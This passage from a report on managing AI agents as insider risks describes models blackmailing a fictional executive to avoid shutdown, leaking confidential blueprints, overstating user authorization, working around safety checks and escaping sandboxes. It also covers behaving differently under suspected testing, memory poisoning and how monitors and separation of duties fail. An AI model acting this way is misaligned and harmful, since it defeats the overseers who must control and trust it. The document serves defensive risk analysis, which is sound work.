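Delegation would have helped only if the tool could reach computers that the compromised engineers couldn't. In that case, the tool was a confused deputy, and a token limited to those engineers' permissions would have stopped it. If the engineers could reach the computers themselves, the token would have carried enough authority and named a real employee, and the tool only saved the hackers some work. The delegate model is therefore a better defense against a poisoned document than against someone who has taken over a user's session.

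According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026), Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers. A company would respond to any stolen account the same way. This works for hijacking because the malicious intent is an outsider's, and the outsider loses control once the credentials stop working.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

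Changing credentials would help much less with a model that misused its access for reasons of its own. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known evidence that models can do this.

Each model played Alex, an agent that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and its instructions made serving American interests its primary goal. It then learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and install a replacement with different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

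The researchers ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. Several models blackmailed him much less often, including GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added a little to the prompt, and then it did in 12% of runs.

They also tried the two pressures separately. In one version, the replacement had the same goals as Alex, so only the shutdown was left. In another, the model's job was safe but its goal conflicted with the company's, and an email that claimed to come from a rival firm asked for confidential blueprints. Results for six of the models show how much the behavior varied:

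| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and shutdown | Blackmail, with shutdown only | Leaked blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. This control matters for an ordinary company because it suggests that these models didn't look for secrets to exploit, even when their access made it easy.

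The scenario can be criticized as contrived, and Anthropic accepts much of that criticism. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off alternatives by including emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was unreachable and that anyone who replaced Kyle would do the same. Because there were so few emails, the affair stood out as something the model was expected to use. An agent with a real inbox would have thousands of dull messages to read and many people to ask for help.

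The experiment shows that ordinary business instructions and access to email could be enough to lead a model to blackmail, without an attacker and without the model misunderstanding the action. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it. The 96% does not estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real employer, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

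A model might also have behaved badly because it recognized a test and played along. The researchers checked this by asking Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those it judged real (59 of about 107) and 6.5% of those it judged a test (21 of 324). If it had been playing along, the blackmail rate should have been higher in the runs it judged a test.

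This result is worrying for anyone who relies on tests, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's belief about whether a run was real. The model reached its own conclusion each time, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it toward blackmail. Anthropic adds that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its action.

### How later models behave

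Evidence about newer models comes from monitored use as well as staged dilemmas. Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks or broken permission controls to finish a task, and in some of these cases it overstated what the user had authorized. Anthropic found the most serious behavior of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception.

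That rate is low, but agents produce a lot of responses. If Mira's agent needed five responses for each of 40 invoices, it would produce 200 in a morning. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, such behavior would occur about once every 50 mornings. A company with 1,000 agents with that workload would see about 20 cases every morning. The true figure could be much lower, because most invoice work gives a model less reason to get around a control than difficult coding does.

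Models have also reached outside the sandboxes meant to confine them. During external testing, a partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the next version, released in November 2026, was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

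Reading files outside a sandbox resembles what Mira's agent did with the colleague's password it found in a shared folder. Even a low rate of such behavior would matter in a large company. If 1,000 agents each found a saved password and 1% used it, ten would log in as someone else, and their actions would be logged under the wrong names. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 probably reaches ordinary customers too, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable, the publicly available version.

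The improvement may be partly due to models behaving better when they suspect a test. The result with Opus 4 is a reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these releases in detail and often disagrees with Anthropic, tentatively accepts its rating of the misalignment risk as low (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

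### Zeal for the task or an aim of its own

An agent that logs in with a colleague's password may only be trying to finish checking invoices. Such overzealousness is still misalignment in a broad sense, since the company didn't intend it, but it is much less alarming than an agent collecting passwords for some purpose of its own.

Anthropic attributes the behavior it saw in Mythos 5.1 to overzealousness, because the behavior was aimed at completing the user's task and not at any independent goal. This is reasonable evidence, since an overzealous agent would probably use extra access for the assigned job and stop when the job was done. An agent with its own goal might take access the job doesn't need, or keep it afterward. A company could check its records for either sign.

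Concealment is a less reliable sign of a secret plan. An agent that exaggerates what the user authorized is being dishonest, but it may only be trying to get past an obstacle to the task. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to. Asserting falsehoods on instruction is excessive obedience, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing a secret plan.

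Even the blackmail study contains some of both. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had an assigned goal to protect and in none when it faced only a shutdown. It seems to have taken its instructions much too seriously. Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs without any assigned goal, so zeal is a less likely explanation. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about what would help the company, and distrust of the setup.

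Leaking the blueprints falls between hijacking and a model acting on its own aims. The models had no evidence that the email really came from a rival firm, so a stranger could have obtained the documents just by claiming to share the model's goal. The model would still have handed them over willingly.

### Whether access control needs to know

The ledger can process a request without information about why the agent sent it. An agent shouldn't be able to use a colleague's password, whether it is confused, hijacked, overzealous or scheming. The Apollo Research memo by Pistillo and colleagues likewise counts mistakes as an insider risk.

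The cause matters more when the company first decides how much access to allow. Suppose the agent wrongly duplicates one payment in 1,000, and the average payment is $3,200. The expected loss is $3.20 per payment, which the company might accept in return for faster work. Average loss is a sensible way to judge the risk from mistakes, but an attacker or a model with its own aims might deliberately seek the largest loss that the permissions allow.

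The response also depends on the cause. After a mistake, the company can add a check for duplicate invoices and turn the agent back on. After a hijacking, it has to find the poisoned invoice, see which other agents read it and cancel any credentials the attacker may have. If the problem is the model, changing the password, cleaning the inbox or replacing the agent with another copy won't help, because every agent running that model may behave the same way in the same situation, including agents in departments where nothing has gone wrong yet.

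Investigators may struggle to tell these causes apart. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a planted document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behavior weeks later, during unrelated work. If Mira's agent read a poisoned invoice on March 2 and misdirected a payment on March 23, the records for March 23 would contain no malicious text, and the agent would seem to have acted on its own. Kim and colleagues also include attackers who plant a hidden trigger in the model, though they consider this less practical. Such a model would look misaligned even though an outsider had chosen its behavior.

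The company therefore has to keep records of what the agent read and what it saved to memory for longer than a single task. It should also find out why the agent misused its access before restoring it. If the company assumes the agent made a mistake and restores access the same day, any poisoned memory will still be there.

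## Whether measures against human insiders work on agents

Mira's company may never find out why its agent misdirected a payment. It has a similar problem with employees, whose motives it can't observe directly. Insider-risk programs therefore combine measures, some of which don't depend on knowing a person's motives. But these measures depend on other facts about people, such as that they have careers to lose and that two people seldom make exactly the same mistake.

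| Measure | Why it works on people | How well it carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | They fear losing a job or a reputation | Poorly and unpredictably |
| Vetting | Past conduct is some guide to future conduct | Tests can be far more thorough, but a model may recognize them |
| Need-to-know limits | Nobody can misuse what they can't reach | Almost unchanged |
| Separation of duties | Two people seldom share an error or a plan | Well only if the checker really differs from the agent |
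| Activity monitoring | Unusual conduct stands out | Better records, but many more actions to check |
| Early intervention | A manager can ease stress or settle a grievance | Partly, by fixing the agent's instructions |
| Removal of access | The person can no longer log in | Well, if it reaches every copy and token |

### Deterrence without a career

If Mira invented a supplier and paid herself, she could lose her job, face prosecution and struggle to find work as a clerk again. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organizations can tolerate giving employees broad authority partly because of such penalties. Employees also have professional norms and the judgment to hold back when a permitted action would be inappropriate. Agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, so a company that copies Mira's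 permissions to an agent loses a safeguard that the permissions don't include.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for agents, argues instead that competent agents will respond to liability, seizure of assets and damage to their reputation, as long as they know about these consequences and the consequences affect their goals. An agent wouldn't need to feel fear for this to work. If Mira's agent learned that it would lose access to the ledger for careless drafts, and it needed the ledger to finish the job, it would have a reason to be careful.

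The experimental evidence that measures against human insiders work on agents is mixed. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot, and in one version they can then pay to punish one another. Among people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that when language models of several sizes played the same game, the option lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

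In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026) had more success with agents that sell products online and invent claims about them. Yu combined a penalty that reduced dishonest sellers' reputation and sales with a step in which the agent reflected on its losses and removed unsupported claims. The combination produced the intended change, but stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not.

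A warning in the agent's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for the threat of dismissal, but the company can still impose consequences itself. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines and professional bans into lower scores, restricted access and exclusion, and these penalties can get stricter after repeated violations. If the payment system suspends the agent after three bad drafts, the suspension protects the company by removing the agent's access, whether or not the prospect of it influences the model.

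Ordinary deterrence still works on the people around the agent. The head of accounts has a career to protect, so she will probably check the agent's permissions more carefully if they are recorded under her name.

### Background checks and pre-deployment tests

A background check on Mira looks at what she did in earlier jobs. A new AI model has no employment history, so the company has to rely on tests. In some respects, tests are much better. The company can give the agent thousands of invoices, including fraudulent ones, and the results apply to every copy that runs the same model with the same instructions and tools, whereas a background check on Mira applies only to her.

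The number of tests matters because serious misbehavior is rare. If an agent does nothing harmful in *n* independent test runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful behavior is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, 3,000 clean runs would rule out rates above 0.1%, and about 30,000 would rule out rates above 0.01%. Running that many tests is feasible for software but not for a job candidate.

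That calculation assumes the agent will behave at work as it did in the tests. But recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 30,000 more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Job candidates also behave well in interviews, so employers check how they behaved when no interviewer was present. Simulated work makes this hard to check for a model, because the model may recognize the simulation. In a follow-up to its blackmail study, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being in an evaluation. It cautions that this doesn't rule out subtler awareness and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones.

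Real work provides better evidence, but a company can't collect it without giving the agent some access. Employers handle this problem with new clerks by putting them on probation. Mira's company could have the agent prepare drafts for a month while a clerk processes the same invoices separately, then compare the results. This wouldn't catch an agent that waits for more access before misbehaving, so if the agent does well, the company should raise its limit somewhat but keep the checks in place.

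### Authority that follows the evidence

The US government vets its cleared workforce continuously, a measure that Pistillo and colleagues want it to adapt to models. Shajari's scheme, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, is one of the more detailed counterparts for agents. At Mira's company it would work roughly like this:

1. The company sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, such as drafting payments of up to $5,000.
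2. It collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and checks whether each item is valid and whether it applies to current conditions.
3. Evidence that passes both checks can support a claim, such as "this agent copies bank details reliably".
4. The company's policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current permissions, which can't exceed the ceiling.
5. When something relevant changes, the system repeats steps 2 to 4. If the permissions change, it also advances a version number, and the payment system rejects actions approved under an earlier number.

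The two checks in step 2 catch different problems. Suppose the agent passed a test on English invoices in March, and in June the company adds suppliers who invoice in French. The March result is still valid, because nobody faked it and it hasn't expired, but it doesn't apply to the French invoices. The system could require a clerk to review those until the agent passes a new test. Switching models could cause the same problem, since evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

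Shajari tested a prototype on an agent that trades shares. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, but live orders above $10,000 needed approval. The simulated market then entered conditions that the agent's tests hadn't covered. The system stopped the agent from trading live and let it only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which needed human approval. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the original permissions.

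Given the same evidence, a less cautious policy kept live trading and set the limit at $5,000. The evidence alone therefore doesn't determine the permissions, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept. In another test, the system approved an order, then reduced the agent's authority before the order went out. The version number was then out of date, so the order never reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's color theme correctly left the agent's permissions unchanged.

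The main difference from vetting people is that the agent did nothing wrong in the trading test. A trader who lost live trading through no fault of her own might resent it. Some agents may not accept losing access calmly either, since some models in Anthropic's blackmail study reacted badly to a planned shutdown. Shajari's design is safer because the agent can't change its own limits or decide whether the evidence about it is good enough.

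Shajari also compares an agent to a new employee who gets more responsibility after doing well under supervision. The prototype only took authority away and restored it, so gradual promotion remains untested. Shajari wrote both the system and its test scenarios, and the broker was simulated. The scheme can't respond to a change that nobody has observed, and it doesn't yet account for agents that behave differently in tests. An attacker could repeatedly plant alarming evidence to get a useful agent restricted. The company would lose time rather than money, but it might be tempted to turn the system off.

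### Two copies of one model are not two people

Separation of duties protects Mira's company because two clerks seldom misread the same invoice in the same way, and because a dishonest clerk risks being reported by the other.

Suppose the company has one agent draft payments and a second copy of the same model check them. Because the copies have the same training, if one misreads a blurry digit, the other often will too. Hidden text that hijacks the first may also hijack the second if it reads the same invoice. If the model has an aim of its own, the second copy probably shares it, so the company can't rely on that copy to report fraud.

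Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little a second copy adds. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities, collecting 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a median correlation of 0.906, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent estimates that *N* answers are worth:

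effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Two answers from one model count as about 1.05 independent answers, and thirty count as about 1.1. Two answers from different models count as about 1.26, because their errors had a correlation of 0.591. When copies of a model debated, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared barely changed. A company therefore shouldn't be reassured when two copies discuss a payment and agree on it.

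These models were fairly small and answered estimation questions, so the exact figures won't carry over to invoices. But larger models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers.

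Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 100 of 10,000 drafts. A checker that misses 10% of them at random lets 10 bad drafts through. If the checker is a copy of the agent and repeats 90 of the mistakes, 90 bad drafts get through, each with two approvals.

Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company was no better than the original.

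Checking an agent's work also requires something to check it against. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent coding agents whether finished code was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers also gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains, and 59% with an outside check, in which they learned only that a request had failed a hidden test and got one chance to repair it.

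*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about code review, where using a different model reduces shared errors but that model can't check the code against what the customer wanted unless someone wrote it down. At Mira's company, the checker should compare each draft with the purchase order and the supplier's record. It might even do this without reading the invoice, so that text hidden there can't affect the check.

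Outside auditors may not solve the problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), two organizations with separate staff, managers and finances can meet a common engineering standard for independence but still license the same model and share its blind spots. If Mira's company hires an audit firm, it should ask which model the firm uses.

People aren't fully independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, partly because people with similar training misread instructions in similar ways. Separating duties is still worthwhile when independence is imperfect, for agents as well as people. If one agent can add suppliers and another can approve payments, an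 attacker has to hijack both. But for large payments, the second approval should come from a person or a fixed rule.

### Five harmful actions among 50,000

Monitoring is supposed to catch what the other measures miss. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies, then triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. This is difficult because nearly everything an agent does is harmless.

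Suppose the company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 5 | 49,995 | 50,000 |
| Alarms per day | 4.5 | about 500 | about 504 |

Only 4.5 of the roughly 504 alarms a day are real, or about one in 112. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the staff need about 17 hours a day to check them all. People who approve agents' actions get careless when nearly all the requests are safe, and the staff checking these alarms could easily do the same. The detector also misses one harmful action every two days.

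A more sensitive detector won't help much. Even if it caught all five, 99% of the alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

Insider-risk programs face the same numerical problem with people, and they deal with it partly by monitoring some people more closely than others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes NIST guidance that warning signs can help officials target their monitoring. A clerk who has resigned, for example, might get more attention during her last two weeks.

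Agents don't resign, but the company can look for other warning signs. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 actions come soon after an agent has read a message from an unknown sender, and these include four of the five harmful ones. If the company runs the same detector on only those actions, it gets about 24 alarms a day, of which 15% are real. That is few enough for someone to check properly. The detector would miss the fifth harmful action, so the company should also check a small random sample of the remaining actions.

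It could instead use a second detector to check the first one's alarms. If their errors were independent, about four real alarms and five false ones would remain. But detectors are often AI models, and two built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second would confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

AI monitors often read the reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts, as well as its actions. The AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Even leading laboratories find monitoring difficult. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Mira's company should therefore put its firmest limits in the payment system, where they don't depend on anyone noticing an alarm.

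### Where software has the advantage

Some parts of an insider-risk program are easier to apply to agents than to people. Mira can read a supplier's price on her screen and repeat it over the phone without the disclosure appearing in any log. An agent reaches the company's systems only through software, which can record every document it receives and every tool call it makes. That software, not the agent, has to produce the record, which covers only the routes the company controls.

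A company can also rerun an agent's decision, which it can't do with a human employee's. If the agent drafts a payment to the wrong account, an investigator can give the same model the same documents and run that step 200 times. If the model chooses the wrong account in 150 runs, but never after the investigator removes one particular invoice, that invoice is very probably the cause.

Replay requires the exact model version and all the information the agent had, including its saved notes. A vendor may retire the model before the investigation starts, and the model may behave differently if it detects that the replay is a test. Still, replay gives the company evidence about the cause that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Nadella wants this when he asks for outcomes that people can reproduce without relying on the model.

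Privacy is also less of an obstacle to monitoring agents. Employees would reasonably object if their employer recorded everything they read and wrote, and the law may limit it. An agent has no comparable claim to privacy. But its records contain other people's information, including Mira's email and her colleagues' salaries, so the company has to restrict who can open them, or the monitoring system would become the easiest place to steal that information.

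Early intervention needs more adapting to work on agents. A manager can reduce a stressed clerk's workload, but there is little reason to think an agent would be safer with fewer invoices. The company can instead look for problems in the agent's instructions. The blackmail in Anthropic's study, for instance, depended on a goal conflict or a threat of replacement. If a sponsor finds that an agent still has instructions to favor local suppliers months after the company dropped that policy, the sponsor can delete them before they cause a bad payment.

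The agent should also have an approved way to report that it is stuck. When the ledger denies it access to a supplier's account, the agent could send the case to the head of accounts and move on to the next invoice. That gives an overzealous agent an alternative to using a colleague's password, though it wouldn't stop one that was seeking access for another purpose.

If intervention fails, the company can remove an agent's access faster and more completely than a person's. A dismissed clerk still remembers what she read and may have friends in the office, while an agent can't act in the company's systems once they refuse its credentials, and the company can delete its notes. But the person in charge has to find every copy of the agent, any helper agents it started and any tokens they still hold, because a helper with an unexpired token could keep drafting payments after everyone thinks the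 agent is off. A version check like Shajari's would stop those drafts at the payment system if it checks the current version number each time.
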